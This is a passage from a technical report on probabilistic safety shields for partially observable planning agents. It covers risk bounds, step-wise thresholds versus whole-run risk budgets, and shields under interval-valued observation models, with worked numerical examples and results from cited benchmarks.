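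The same happens at values below one. If the agent in the crossing example has a fourth action, waiting, which is harmless and provides no reading, the minimal risk falls to zero. Backups that start from the crossing policies still lower U(0.5) only to 0.106, because waiting before crossing does not make it safer.

The program must therefore add the α-vector of a complete, evaluated fallback policy. The vector for "wait forever" is zero in both states, so adding it immediately lowers the upper bound to zero.

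The risks of a fallback policy solve a system of linear equations, but this system can have more than one solution. For waiting, the equation is x = x, which every number satisfies. The program should first find the states from which the policy can never reach Bad and set their risks to zero. The remaining equations then have a unique solution. If the program solves them by iterating upwards from zero and stops early, it underestimates the fallback's risk, as in the example with 0.7248 and 0.75. It should solve the equations exactly or use a method that also bounds the risk from above.

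Chakraborty and colleagues observed the effect of a missing fallback when they tested Storm on grids where a robot only has to avoid holes and cannot tell the safe cells apart. On the 5-by-5 grids, Storm explored about 18 million beliefs in nearly four minutes but could not guarantee any probability of staying safe above zero, so its upper bound on the risk was one. They explain that Storm had no safe policy to use at the beliefs where exploration stopped. A tool that searches directly for controllers took less than a hundredth of a second to find memoryless policies that stay safe with probability above 0.5.

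Winning supports also give a usable starting bound in tasks that never end. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) uses them for requirements written in linear temporal logic. Its guarantee is the largest probability the belief assigns to any one certified winning support, which is the complement of the bound 1 − b(W). In one example, a planner that stops a simulation as soon as any sampled state enters a winning support can guarantee only 0.1, while exploring further leads to a belief with a guarantee of 0.73.

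### Upper bounds from controllers

A finite-state controller is a finite-memory policy written as a state machine, with one node for each memory state. Each node has an α-vector, so a controller found by any method can improve U. Three tools search for good controllers in different ways.

Storm uses the value of a known policy wherever it stops exploring the belief MDP. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) reports that this often gives tight bounds with little computation, on models with up to tens of thousands of states.

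They also propose belief clipping, which shifts a small amount of probability to turn a belief into one from a finite set. A version for risk works as follows. If b = (1 − Δ) · g + Δ · c for some beliefs g and c, the agent can behave as if its belief were g and count the remaining part as lost. This gives

R*(b) ≤ (1 − Δ) · U(g) + Δ.

The winning-support bound is the special case in which g has zero risk. Clipping can make the bound loose when risks are small. In the crossing example, replacing belief 0.81 with 0.8 requires Δ = 0.05 and gives a bound of about 0.13, while the true minimal risk is below 0.09.

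PAYNT, the tool that solved the grids with holes, searches among controllers with few nodes and evaluates each candidate exactly. If the number of nodes n is fixed and the controller makes no random choices, the problem is finite. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) describes it as NP-complete and reduces it to a search for memoryless policies by making n copies of every state and observation. A failed search proves only that no controller of that size is good enough, so it gives no lower bound on the minimal risk.

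The number of candidate controllers grows very quickly with the number of nodes. In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot has to go right 50 times and then down, which requires a controller that counts its steps. PAYNT found no solution within ten minutes. Their method, which learns a controller from a planner's output, found one with 53 nodes in 139 seconds. Their method did worse than PAYNT on the larger grids with holes, where a single node is usually enough. On the 20-by-20 grids with a required safety probability of 0.5, PAYNT solved four of five cases and their method solved none.

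*Search and Explore* introduces SAYNT, which alternates between PAYNT and Storm. PAYNT's controllers give Storm better values at the frontier, and Storm's results guide PAYNT's search. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, SAYNT's policy for Drone 4-1 had a success probability of 0.890, slightly better than HSVI-RP's 0.884. On Refuel20 it reached only 0.204, compared with HSVI-RP's 0.328. SAYNT also found nearly optimal policies on several smaller models but ran until the time limit, because it had no upper bound on the success probability to show that they were nearly optimal.

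HSVI-RP starts from policies that repeat one action, and on most of the benchmarks these have no chance of success. Ho and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by starting HSVI-RP from PAYNT's controllers instead. For pure avoidance, these controllers would also supply the evaluated fallback that the upper bound requires.

Barrier certificates avoid exploring individual beliefs. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) looks for a function of time and belief that is negative at the start, is positive at time τ for every belief that gives the unsafe states more than λ probability, and never increases when the belief changes. If such a function exists, no sequence of actions and observations can lead to one of those beliefs at time τ. When Bad is absorbing, λ is then also an upper bound on the probability of a violation by time τ. The method searches for polynomial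 functions with sum-of-squares programming, a form of convex optimisation. The basic certificate covers all possible actions, so the agent would need no shield until time τ. A second version covers a given policy and could certify a fallback. Both versions require the limit to hold after every possible observation, not just on average, so they can't certify any positive risk if violations are visible.

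### The three-way test

With both bounds available, a shield can distinguish a dangerous action from one it has not analysed well enough. It first computes bounds on the action's risk from the bounds at the possible next beliefs:

U(b, a) = Σ_o P(o | b, a) · U(b') and L(b, a) = Σ_o P(o | b, a) · L(b').

It then applies this rule, which combines the published bounds with the threshold rule:

- If U(b, a) ≤ δ, permit the action.
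- If L(b, a) > δ, block the action.
- Otherwise, refine the bounds. If time runs out, block the action.

For the first look in the crossing example, the quarter-step grid gives a lower bound of 0.058, and the policy that crosses at a lead of two gives an upper bound of 0.113.

| Threshold δ | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Permit | The upper bound 0.113 is within the threshold |
| 0.11 | Refine or block | The threshold lies between the bounds |
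| 0.05 | Block | The lower bound 0.058 exceeds the threshold |

The initial bounds are inconclusive at both δ = 0.11 and δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.11, the shield can run a trial down each side of the ladder of leads, with backups at leads of two, one and zero. This lowers the upper bound to 0.109, so the shield permits the look. At δ = 0.1, adding the beliefs at leads of up to two to the lower bound raises it to 0.104. This shows that no policy would meet the threshold, so the shield can block the look.

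As with a grid, most of this work can happen before deployment. If an action remains undecided during the run, the shield can start new trials from the current belief, which concentrates computation on situations that arise.

A shield that blocks undecided actions never allows an action whose risk exceeds δ, and it blocks fewer actions unnecessarily when the gap between the bounds is narrower. When no action passes, the shield can take the action associated with the best α-vector at b, and U(b) then bounds the risk of following the stored policies from b.

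## What do step-by-step thresholds guarantee over a whole run?

Suppose a shield could compute every action risk exactly. With δ = 0.12 in the crossing example, it would permit a look at every belief the agent can reach, because the risk of looking is highest at the start, at 0.106, and falls towards 0.02 as one side gains more readings. The shield would therefore never block an agent that looks 50 times, but those looks cause a violation with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64. Each look passes the threshold because its risk is calculated as if the agent will follow the safest policy afterwards, which this agent never does.

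Lowering the threshold enough to limit risk over a whole run is impractical. A permitted action causes an immediate violation with probability at most δ, so n permitted actions cause at least one with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. To keep this bound within 0.12 for 50 steps, δ would have to be about 0.0026, and the shield would then block every action at the start.

### Counting the extra risk

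A short calculation, derived here, shows where the missing risk goes. Call R*(b, a) − R*(b) the extra risk of action a at belief b. It is zero for the safest action. The total risk of any policy is then

R*(b_0) + the expected sum of the extra risks of its actions,

where b_0 is the initial belief. To see this, follow the minimal risk of the current belief during a run. Each action raises it, on average, by exactly the extra risk of that action. In the long run it tends to one if a violation occurs and to zero if none does, so its average final value is the probability of a violation.

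For example, crossing at a lead of two has a risk of 0.0588, about 0.007 more than the minimal risk there of 0.0518. An agent that always crosses at a lead of two reaches that lead with probability 0.943, so crossing there adds 0.0067 and raises the total risk from its minimum of 0.106 to 0.113. For an agent that never crosses, the extra risk comes from looks taken at leads of three or more, and each of these looks adds between 0.018 and 0.020.

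The threshold rule limits the extra risk of each action to δ − R*(b). It puts no limit on the sum.

### When no action passes

The threshold rule can also leave the agent with no permitted action partway through a run. Suppose δ = 0.12 and an action leads to a belief with a minimal risk of zero with probability 0.9, and to one with a minimal risk of 0.4 with probability 0.1. The action's risk is 0.04, so the shield permits it. One time in ten, the agent then reaches the second belief, where even the safest action has a risk of 0.4, so the rule permits nothing. Better approximations would not prevent this, because the probabilities and risks in this example are already exact.

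The usual repair is to permit actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one, as Brorholt and colleagues do with their margin κ. With κ = 0.05, their rule would permit actions with a risk of up to 0.45 at the bad belief. The agent can continue, but each action can add up to 0.05 of extra risk, so ten actions can add up to 0.5 to the total. With κ = 0 the repair adds no extra risk, but the agent can choose only between actions that tie for safest.

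A shield could instead refuse any action that might lead to such a belief. It would then block an action with a risk of 0.04 even though the threshold is 0.12.

### No shield is both fully safe and fully permissive

Relative thresholds also let risk accumulate. In an example by Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can move on safely or take a step that causes a violation with probability 0.1. The third state carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The minimal risk is therefore 0.1 in every state, and one risky step raises the risk to 0.19. A relative shield with a factor of 0.5 permits the risky step in both states, because 0.5 · 0.19 is less than 0.1. An agent that takes both risky steps has a total risk of 0.271.

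Suppose the total risk must not exceed 0.2. This allows one risky step but not two, so the shield must remember whether the agent has already taken one, although memory alone cannot solve the whole problem.

Let ν be the limit on the total risk from the start of the run. Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if every agent it supervises has a total risk of at most ν. They call it permissive if it never interferes with an agent whose own policy meets this limit. The classical shield has both properties for ν = 0. They prove that, for every ν strictly between zero and one, some models have no shield with both properties.

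The proof for ν = 0.5 uses a model with one random step. The agent moves to a left state or a right state with probability 0.5 each. In either state it can choose a safe action or an action that certainly leads to Bad. Consider three policies:

- The reckless policy takes the dangerous action in both states. Its total risk is one.
- The left-risk policy takes the dangerous action only in the left state. Its total risk is 0.5, which is within the limit.
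- The right-risk policy takes it only in the right state, and also has a total risk of 0.5.

A safe shield must stop the reckless policy in at least one state. If it stops that policy in the left state, it also stops the left-risk policy there, because both policies have produced the same history and propose the same action. Likewise, if it stops the reckless policy in the right state, it also stops the right-risk policy. Either way, the shield interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

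For other values of ν, the same proof works if the first step sometimes leads directly to Bad or to safety. The theorem also applies to shields over beliefs, because an MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state. More computation or better bounds on the minimal risk cannot remove the conflict, since the shield in the proof already has an exact model but lacks information about what the agent would have done in the other state.

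### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield observes only one run, so its design requires an assumption about the runs that did not happen. Heck and colleagues define one shield for each extreme assumption.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other branch. It keeps a running total, the incurred risk, and at each step adds the extra risk of the agent's choice multiplied by the probability of the history so far. It permits a choice as long as the total stays within ν minus the minimal risk at the start. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

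This shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit. It guarantees only that the choices seen so far could belong to such a policy, which can be far too weak. In the crossing example with ν = 0.12, the allowance is 0.12 − 0.106 = 0.014. If an agent always tries to look and its first seven readings all agree, the shield blocks the next look. But if the first three readings do not all agree, the exact history is so improbable that its incurred risk can never reach 0.014, so the shield lets the agent look until a violation occurs. By this report's own calculation, the agent's total risk is above 0.5, more than four times the limit.

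The pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on every other branch. It computes the incurred safety by adding up how much each choice lowers the worst risk the agent could still incur, again weighted by the probability of the history. It lets the agent choose freely only when the incurred safety is at least the maximal risk at the start minus ν.

This shield always keeps the total risk within ν, but it may permit very few actions. In the crossing example, the maximal risk is one because the agent could look forever. With ν = 0.12, the incurred safety would have to reach 0.88. Looking contributes nothing, crossing immediately contributes 0.5, and after the first look no single history has a probability above 0.49. The incurred safety therefore never reaches 0.88, so the agent may take only the safest action at every belief.

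Both shields are cheap to run. They need only the minimal or maximal risks and one running total.

### Saturated shields and what they achieve in practice

A shield can be safe without assuming the worst about every branch. In the two-state model, a shield fixed in advance can permit the dangerous action on the left but not on the right, which keeps the total risk at or below 0.5 whatever the agent does. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it is safe and no other safe shield permits everything it permits and more. Permitting the dangerous action only on the right gives another saturated shield, and no general principle favours one over the other.

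They prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP with a safe policy, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm. Their practical method approaches such a shield step by step:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take a recorded history together with the choice the agent made there, and add this choice to the permitted ones.
3. Compute the total risk of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would permit. If it exceeds ν, remove the choice again.
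4. Repeat with the next recorded choice.

The order matters, because a useless choice admitted early may use up risk that a useful one needs later. The method can work offline from a log, or online by updating the shield between episodes. Updating it during an episode would be unsafe. In the two-state model, the shield would then admit the dangerous action on whichever side the run went.

Heck and colleagues tested a slippery corridor, a power-management model and two drone-delivery models, the largest with about 87,000 states. They ran each model with three agents (greedy, timid and random) and three limits, and the table gives four of the 36 cases. Each entry shows the total risk, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The additive shield has no memory and compares each choice with the safest one, using a margin instead of a factor.

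| Model and agent | Limit ν | Risk without a shield | Additive | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, random | 0.05 | 0.733 | 0.000 / 12% | 0.731 / 100% | 0.000 / 12% | 0.049 / 13% | 0.050 / 14% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479 / 100% | 0.161 / 100% | 0.000 / 77% | 0.047 / 84% | 0.050 / 85% |
| Smaller drone model, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 / 100% | 0.242 / 100% | 0.000 / 21% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.200 / 66% |
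| Larger drone model, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139 / 92% | 0.586 / 97% | 0.000 / 16% | 0.197 / 73% | 0.200 / 74% |

The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in all four cases, and in the corridor it barely changed the risk. The pessimistic shield behaved like the classical one. The constructed shields used nearly all the allowed risk, and in the larger drone model this let the greedy agent make more than four times as many of its own choices as under the pessimistic shield.

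The additive shield had no effect in two of these cases and was as strict as the classical shield in another. In the larger drone model, though, it met the limit and permitted more than any constructed shield. A memoryless threshold can therefore suit a particular agent very well, but a designer cannot tell from its definition when it will. The relative shield permitted no risky choice in any benchmark because every benchmark had a policy with zero risk.

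The offline shields in these tests used a million steps of recorded behaviour. The amount of data is a greater concern for beliefs, because the method stores complete histories and noisy readings make a long history less likely to recur.

Heck and colleagues also tested constructed shields that ignore the history. These sometimes permitted more than the offline shield and often much less. Such a shield over beliefs can work well in a small model. In the crossing example, suppose the shield permits only looks at leads of zero, one and two, and crossing on the apparently free side at leads of two or more. The riskiest policy it permits crosses at a lead of two and has a total risk of 0.113, so the shield meets ν = 0.12 without memory. If it also permitted looks at a lead of three, an agent could reach a total risk of at least 0.127.

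This suggests a general check, derived here, that restricts the belief MDP to the permitted actions and computes an upper bound on the maximal probability of reaching Bad. The adversarial grid bound of Bork and colleagues applies directly because it never underestimates that maximum.

### A risk budget over beliefs

A shield can also bound the total risk by tracking a risk budget c along with the belief. The rule below extends a published method for MDPs to beliefs, and the extension is derived here.

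Assume first that violations are visible. Let v(b, a) be the probability that action a causes a violation immediately. The shield permits a at belief b if it can assign a non-negative budget c_o to every other observation o such that

v(b, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) · c_o ≤ c.

After observation o, the agent continues from the updated belief with budget c_o. The immediate risk plus the average of the budgets c_o must not exceed the current budget.

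If the agent takes only permitted actions, its total risk is at most the initial budget c. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Within zero steps, the probability of a violation is zero, which is at most c because budgets are never negative. Suppose the claim holds for t steps from every belief and budget. The probability of a violation within t + 1 steps is then at most v(b, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) · c_o, which the rule keeps at or below c. The bound holds for every t, so it holds for the whole run.

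If violations can go unnoticed, each budget must be at least the probability that the belief assigns to Bad. The same proof then works, starting from that probability.

The proof uses no bound on the minimal risk, so even a shield with a poor estimate of R*(b) can enforce the budget. In the crossing example, each look adds 0.02 to the risk, so an initial budget of 0.12 allows at most six looks on average and rules out the agent that looks 50 times.

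### Splitting 0.12 over two looks

The rule does not specify how to divide the budget between observations, and a bad division can leave the agent with no permitted action, even with only two observations.

The first look uses 0.02 of the risk budget and leaves 0.10. The agent survives with probability 0.98, and the two readings are equally likely, so the budget after either reading can be 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.102. From belief 0.8, the second look uses 0.02 and leaves 0.082. The second reading agrees with the first with probability 0.6664 and contradicts it with probability 0.3136. The table compares two ways to divide the remaining 0.082 between these outcomes, where U is the risk of a fallback policy that crosses at a lead of two.

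| Situation | Belief | U | Equal split | Split that respects U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| One reading | 0.8 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Two readings that agree | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.084 | 0.070 |
| Two readings that disagree | 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.113 |

With the equal split, an agent whose readings disagree returns to belief 0.5 with a budget of 0.084. Every policy from there has a risk of at least 0.106. On some later branch, the shield must have no action to permit, because if it always had one, the agent's risk would stay within 0.084.

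The other split gives the agent more budget when its readings disagree. The budget then rises from 0.102 to 0.113, which is allowed because the rule restricts only the average, and the agent can follow the fallback policy to the end. If the readings agree, the budget is 0.070, which is enough either to cross immediately, at a risk of 0.059, or to look again.

### Which bound keeps an action available?

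To avoid empty permitted sets, the shield can require c_o ≥ U(b_o) for every observation, where b_o is the belief after o and U is an upper bound on the minimal risk. The bound must also satisfy

min_a [v(b, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) · U(b_o)] ≤ U(b)

at every belief that the agent can reach. In other words, a backup must not increase it. If the current budget is at least U(b), the action that attains this minimum is always permitted, because the shield can set each new budget to U(b_o). The new budgets again meet the requirement, so the argument repeats for the rest of the run.

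The stored risk values must be consistent with one another as well as being upper bounds. Each belief's value must be at least the risk of some available action, calculated from the values stored for the beliefs that can follow. Suppose a designer stores the correct value 0.106 for belief 0.5 and the trivial bound of one everywhere else. Every value is a valid upper bound, but a look from 0.5 would need a budget of one after each reading, which is impossible with an initial budget of 0.12. The shield therefore blocks the first look even though a suitable policy exists. A set of α-vectors, each giving the risk of one policy, is consistent if it also contains the vectors for every policy that those policies switch to later.

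A lower bound L gives no such protection. At belief 0.5, the quarter-step grid gives L = 0.058. A shield that requires only c_o ≥ L(b_o) would accept the equal split, because 0.084 exceeds 0.058. The total risk can then reach 0.129 if the shield switches to the fallback whenever the readings disagree and the agent spends its full budget when they agree. A lower bound can therefore make the fallback necessary and push the total risk over the promised limit, even though the budget rule itself is sound.

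### Budgets in published shields

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this construction for MDPs with known probabilities. They add a "safety level" between zero and one to each state. With each action, the agent also chooses a level for each possible next state. The average of these levels may not exceed the current level, and no level may fall below an upper bound that a backup does not increase. They prove that every memoryless policy in this enlarged MDP keeps the original agent's total risk within the initial level, during and after training.

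They compute this upper bound with methods such as sound value iteration, since ordinary value iteration can stop too low.

This shield guarantees the limit, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that an agent trained under it can earn nearly as much reward as the best safe policy if the upper bound is tight. By this report's own derivation, their result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because their agent gives the shield more information. In the model with two states and ν = 0.5, the agent must divide the risk budget between the states before the random step. The left-risk policy assigns a risk of 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, and the right-risk policy does the opposite. The reckless policy would need 1 for both, which exceeds the budget. These assignments let the shield distinguish the three policies before any of them does harm.

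The same argument works for beliefs. An agent following a policy whose total risk is within the budget can report the policy's remaining risk after each observation. These numbers satisfy the budget rule, so a shield with exact minimal risks would permit every such policy. If the shield used a looser upper bound on the minimal risks, it would reject policies whose risk is below that bound. The agent must also produce the extra numbers. An agent that only proposes actions needs a separate program to divide the budget, and that program's assumptions about the other branches again determine which policies the shield permits.

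When the agent's choice would exceed the budget, a shield can mix it with a safer action instead of rejecting it completely. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) mixes the agent's choice with the estimated safest action so that the expected cost stays within the budget. In the crossing example, if the budget is 0.12 and the agent proposes to cross immediately at a risk of 0.5, mixing that action with the safest policy, which has a risk of 0.106, would let the agent cross immediately with a probability of about 0.036. The average risk is then within the budget, but the runs in which the agent crosses immediately still carry a risk of 0.5. PROSH learns its estimate of future costs from experience, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

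### Should the budget hold on every branch?

A limit on average cost permits behaviour that many designers would reject. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels. Tunnel A earns more reward but has a 0.5 probability of being rocky, and rocks cause damage with a cost of 10. The expected cost may not exceed 5. If a sensor that is right 80% of the time indicates rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The best policy under the usual constraint still enters it, because a reading of "no rocks" would have reduced the expected cost to 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is within the limit.

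They call this "stochastic self-destruction" because the rover deliberately exceeds the limit on one branch even though tunnel B would have respected it. A risk budget that only has to hold on average permits the same plan, with 8 assigned to the bad reading and 2 to the good one.

An alternative is to apply the limit after every history. The costs expected along the history so far, plus the expected future costs, must stay within the original limit. The agent's remaining allowance is therefore the same whichever observation it receives next, and low expected costs on one branch cannot offset high ones on another. The best policy then never needs random choices, and its decisions at a later belief match those of an agent that plans afresh from that belief with the remaining allowance. Neither is generally true when the limit applies only at the start.

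The stricter rule can be too restrictive for an agent that has to gather information. Suppose it applies to the crossing example without discounting, and a violation counts as one. Every look reduces the allowance by 0.02, whatever the reading. If the readings keep contradicting each other, the agent can't wait forever for a lead of two, so on some branch it must cross at a lead of one or less. The lowest limit that any policy can meet is 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, by looking once and then crossing. By this report's own calculation, a limit of 0.12 therefore leaves no admissible policy, even though the safest policy has a total risk of 0.106.

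A shield over beliefs can instead combine an average budget for the whole run with the threshold rule at each step. The budget stops the agent from looking forever, and the threshold stops it from taking a dangerous action after a bad reading just because the average risk is low. If damage from rocks counted as a violation, a threshold of 0.5 would block tunnel A after the sensor indicated rocks, because the action risk would then be 0.8. In the crossing example, a budget and a threshold of 0.12 are compatible, because no belief has a minimal risk above 0.106. If some reachable beliefs have a minimal risk above the threshold, the combined rule again needs a fallback for them. If the U that constrains the budgets is the fallback's risk, switching to the fallback keeps the total risk within the initial budget.

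## What if the observation probabilities are known only within intervals?

Errors in the observation probabilities make the belief inaccurate. In the crossing example, the agent knows that each reading is right about the hazard's side with probability 0.8. The designer of a real robot would have to estimate this number by comparing readings with the truth. If 80 out of 100 readings are right, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 0.71 to 0.87.

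An error in this estimate grows as readings accumulate. The table shows, for three possible accuracies, the risk of crossing on the side that appears free.

| Lead | Accuracy 0.7 | Accuracy 0.8 | Accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

With δ = 0.11, a shield computed with an accuracy of 0.8 permits crossing at a lead of two. If the true accuracy is 0.7, the risk of that crossing is 0.155.

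Scarbro and Mangal designed their shield for this situation, with neural network perception in mind. They model the agent as an interval POMDP, whose transition probabilities are known but whose observation probabilities Z(o | s) can each lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. The shield tracks a belief envelope, a set that contains every belief consistent with the history and the intervals.

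### Intervals from labelled data

The designer estimates the intervals from a test set labeled with the true states. For each state s, the designer counts how often the perception system reported each observation. The Clopper–Pearson method turns each count into an interval that contains the true probability with at least the chosen confidence, whatever the sample size. Scarbro and Mangal prefer it to the narrower Wilson interval, which can miss the true value too often in small samples. An observation that never occurred in 100 samples gets an upper limit of about 0.036 at 95% confidence, so the shield still accounts for it.

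The guarantee requires every interval to contain its true value. If the interval for observation o in state s misses with probability at most α(s, o), then by the union bound all intervals hold with probability at least λ, which is one minus the sum of the α(s, o). A model with 16 states and 16 observations has 256 intervals, so λ = 0.95 allows each a miss probability of about 0.0002 if the total is split equally. The experiments use a significance level of 0.05. If that level were applied to each interval separately, the union bound would give no joint guarantee.

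Because the intervals are conditional on the state, they remain valid when the agent visits some states more often than they appear in the test set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* instead uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Scarbro and Mangal point out that the usual conformal guarantee assumes that deployment data resemble the calibration data. Their intervals also fail if the perception system behaves differently in deployment, for example in fog that the test set did not include.

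The POMDP update also assumes that perception errors at successive steps are independent once the states are known. A camera that misreads the same patch of runway ten frames in a row breaks this assumption, and the agent becomes far too confident.

### What the shield measures

Scarbro and Mangal start from a shield for an agent that can see the state. For each state s, this shield has a set Ω(s) of permitted actions. They lift it to beliefs with the score

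φ_a(b) = the total probability under b of the states s in which Ω(s) contains a.

The lifted shield permits action a if this score is at least β for every belief in the envelope.

The score does not always equal one minus the action risk R*(b, a). In the crossing example, the two are equal for crossing on the right. That action is safe when the hazard is on the left, so its score is the belief in "hazard left". The two differ for looking, which has an immediate risk of 0.02 in both states. The score of a look is one at every belief if the known-state shield allows that risk, and zero at every belief if it doesn't, but the true action risk of the first look is 0.106.

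An action with a perfect score can also carry a much larger risk. Suppose the agent must enter the passage before it crosses, and once inside can neither turn back nor take another reading. An agent that sees the hazard can enter safely, so the known-state shield permits entering in both states, and the score is one. At belief 0.5, however, entering has an action risk of 0.5. One step later, each crossing has a score of 0.5, and a shield with β = 0.95 blocks both. Like the QMDP bound, the score wrongly assumes that the agent will see the state after its next action.

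### Why the exact set of beliefs is hard to store

An interval model produces a different belief for each choice of observation probabilities. At every step, the worst case may combine an extreme belief from the previous step with the upper or lower limit on the observation probability in each state. The number of extreme beliefs can therefore multiply at each update, which is why Scarbro and Mangal reject exact tracking.

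Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this growth can be exponential in a closely related problem. They study a monitor that sees only observations while an unknown scheduler influences the transitions. In one family of models with 2n + 1 states, the set of possible beliefs has 2^n corners after three observations. With n = 20, that is about a million corners for 41 states. In a variant of these models, the monitor cannot safely discard any corner, because each one determines the highest risk after some continuation of the observations.

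*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that any POMDP with uncertain transitions and observations can be rewritten so that only the transitions are uncertain.

Scarbro and Mangal also warn that the exact set can lose its convexity, meaning that a mixture of two possible beliefs may not be possible. This cannot happen in their model, by an argument derived for this report. A state's weight before normalisation is its predicted probability times an observation probability from that state's interval. Mixing two such weights gives the mixed prediction times a weighted average of the two observation probabilities, which lies in the same interval. Normalisation also preserves convexity, so the obstacle to using the exact set is its number of corners.

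### Updating the envelope with linear programs

Instead of the exact set, the shield stores a larger set with a simple shape. In the experiments, this set is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. After action a and observation o, the shield computes new limits with linear programs, optimisation problems in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

1. **Transition.** For a belief b in the old envelope, compute the prediction y(s') = Σ_s T(s, a, s') · b(s). This step is already linear.
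2. **Observation.** Multiply each y(s) by an unknown observation probability w(s) from its interval to get the weight u(s). A product of two unknowns is not linear, so the program replaces it with a McCormick relaxation, four linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies.
3. **Normalisation.** The new belief is u(s) divided by the sum of all weights. The Charnes–Cooper transformation removes this division by multiplying every variable by a common factor, chosen so that the weights add up to one.
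4. **Projection.** Find the largest and smallest possible value of the new belief in each of a fixed list of directions. For a box, the directions are the individual states, so n states require 2n linear programs.

The McCormick inequalities use known limits on both factors. If y lies between y⁻ and y⁺ and w lies between w⁻ and w⁺, they are

u ≥ w⁻y + y⁻w − y⁻w⁻ and u ≥ w⁺y + y⁺w − y⁺w⁺,

u ≤ w⁻y + y⁺w − y⁺w⁻ and u ≤ w⁺y + y⁻w − y⁻w⁺.

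Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with a two-state example in which the state never changes. The belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent receives observation o. The original intervals for the probability of o are [0.65, 0.95] in state 1 and [0.10, 0.50] in state 2. In each state, the probabilities of o and the only other observation must add up to one, which narrows these intervals to [0.7, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.4].

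The new belief in state 1 is lowest when the old belief is 0.4, w(1) is 0.7 and w(2) is 0.4:

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.538.

The belief in state 1 is highest with the opposite limits, at 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.871, so the envelope changes from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.538, 0.871]. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6, because the lower bound of 0.538 lies between the two thresholds. A shield that used the middle of every interval would compute a belief of 0.727 and permit the action even at β = 0.7.

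### Where the envelope loses precision

The McCormick relaxation does not enlarge the set of possible new beliefs in this construction, by another argument derived here. With y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the inequalities allow u to lie between 0.39 and 0.41, although the exact product is 0.40. But w can vary between 0.7 and 0.9, and over that range both the inequalities and the exact product allow u between 0.35 and 0.45. The two ranges of u match for every y, and the new belief depends only on u.

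The box loses precision. Suppose the possible beliefs in a four-state model are the mixtures of (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4). An action that is safe in the first two states has a score of 0.5 at all of these beliefs. The smallest box around them also contains (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), where the score is 0.2. Also bounding the sum of the first two probabilities would prevent this error but require two more linear programs per update.

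The shield also allows the observation probabilities to change at every step. In the crossing example with accuracies between 0.7 and 0.9, the belief in "hazard left" can be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.79 after one "left" and one "right" reading. After five readings of each kind, the range is 0.001 to 0.999. If the accuracy were unknown but constant, and the same for both sides, the belief would be exactly 0.5 in both cases.

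A shield could avoid the box because it needs only the lowest score for the history that occurred. Junges and colleagues show that the corresponding monitoring problem can be solved in polynomial time. Their algorithm makes one copy of the model for each observation and sends runs that disagree with the observations back to the start. The highest risk then becomes an ordinary reachability probability. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to hidden Markov models with interval probabilities, which are like interval POMDPs without actions.

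The same idea works for the lifted shield. If each weight u(s) must lie between w⁻(s) · y(s) and w⁺(s) · y(s), a single linear program can contain all the updates since the start of the run and normalise only at the end. Its minimum is the exact lowest score, according to a derivation made for this report. The program grows with the length of the run, but a shield could keep the last few steps in this form and use a box for all earlier steps. Scarbro and Mangal's experiments do not include a shield of this kind.

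### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns a single step. If the true observation probabilities lie in the intervals, the envelope contains the true belief. Therefore, whenever the shield permits an action, the known-state shield would permit it in the true state with probability at least β, given the history. The theorem holds for any known-state shield, so what it implies about safety depends on that shield.

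The second theorem covers a run of H steps and needs more assumptions. There must be a set C of safe states such that:

- the agent certainly starts in C;
- from every state in C, each action that the known-state shield permits keeps the agent in C with probability at least γ;
- the agent takes only actions that the lifted shield permits.

Then, with probability at least λ over the labelled data, the agent stays in C for all H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H.

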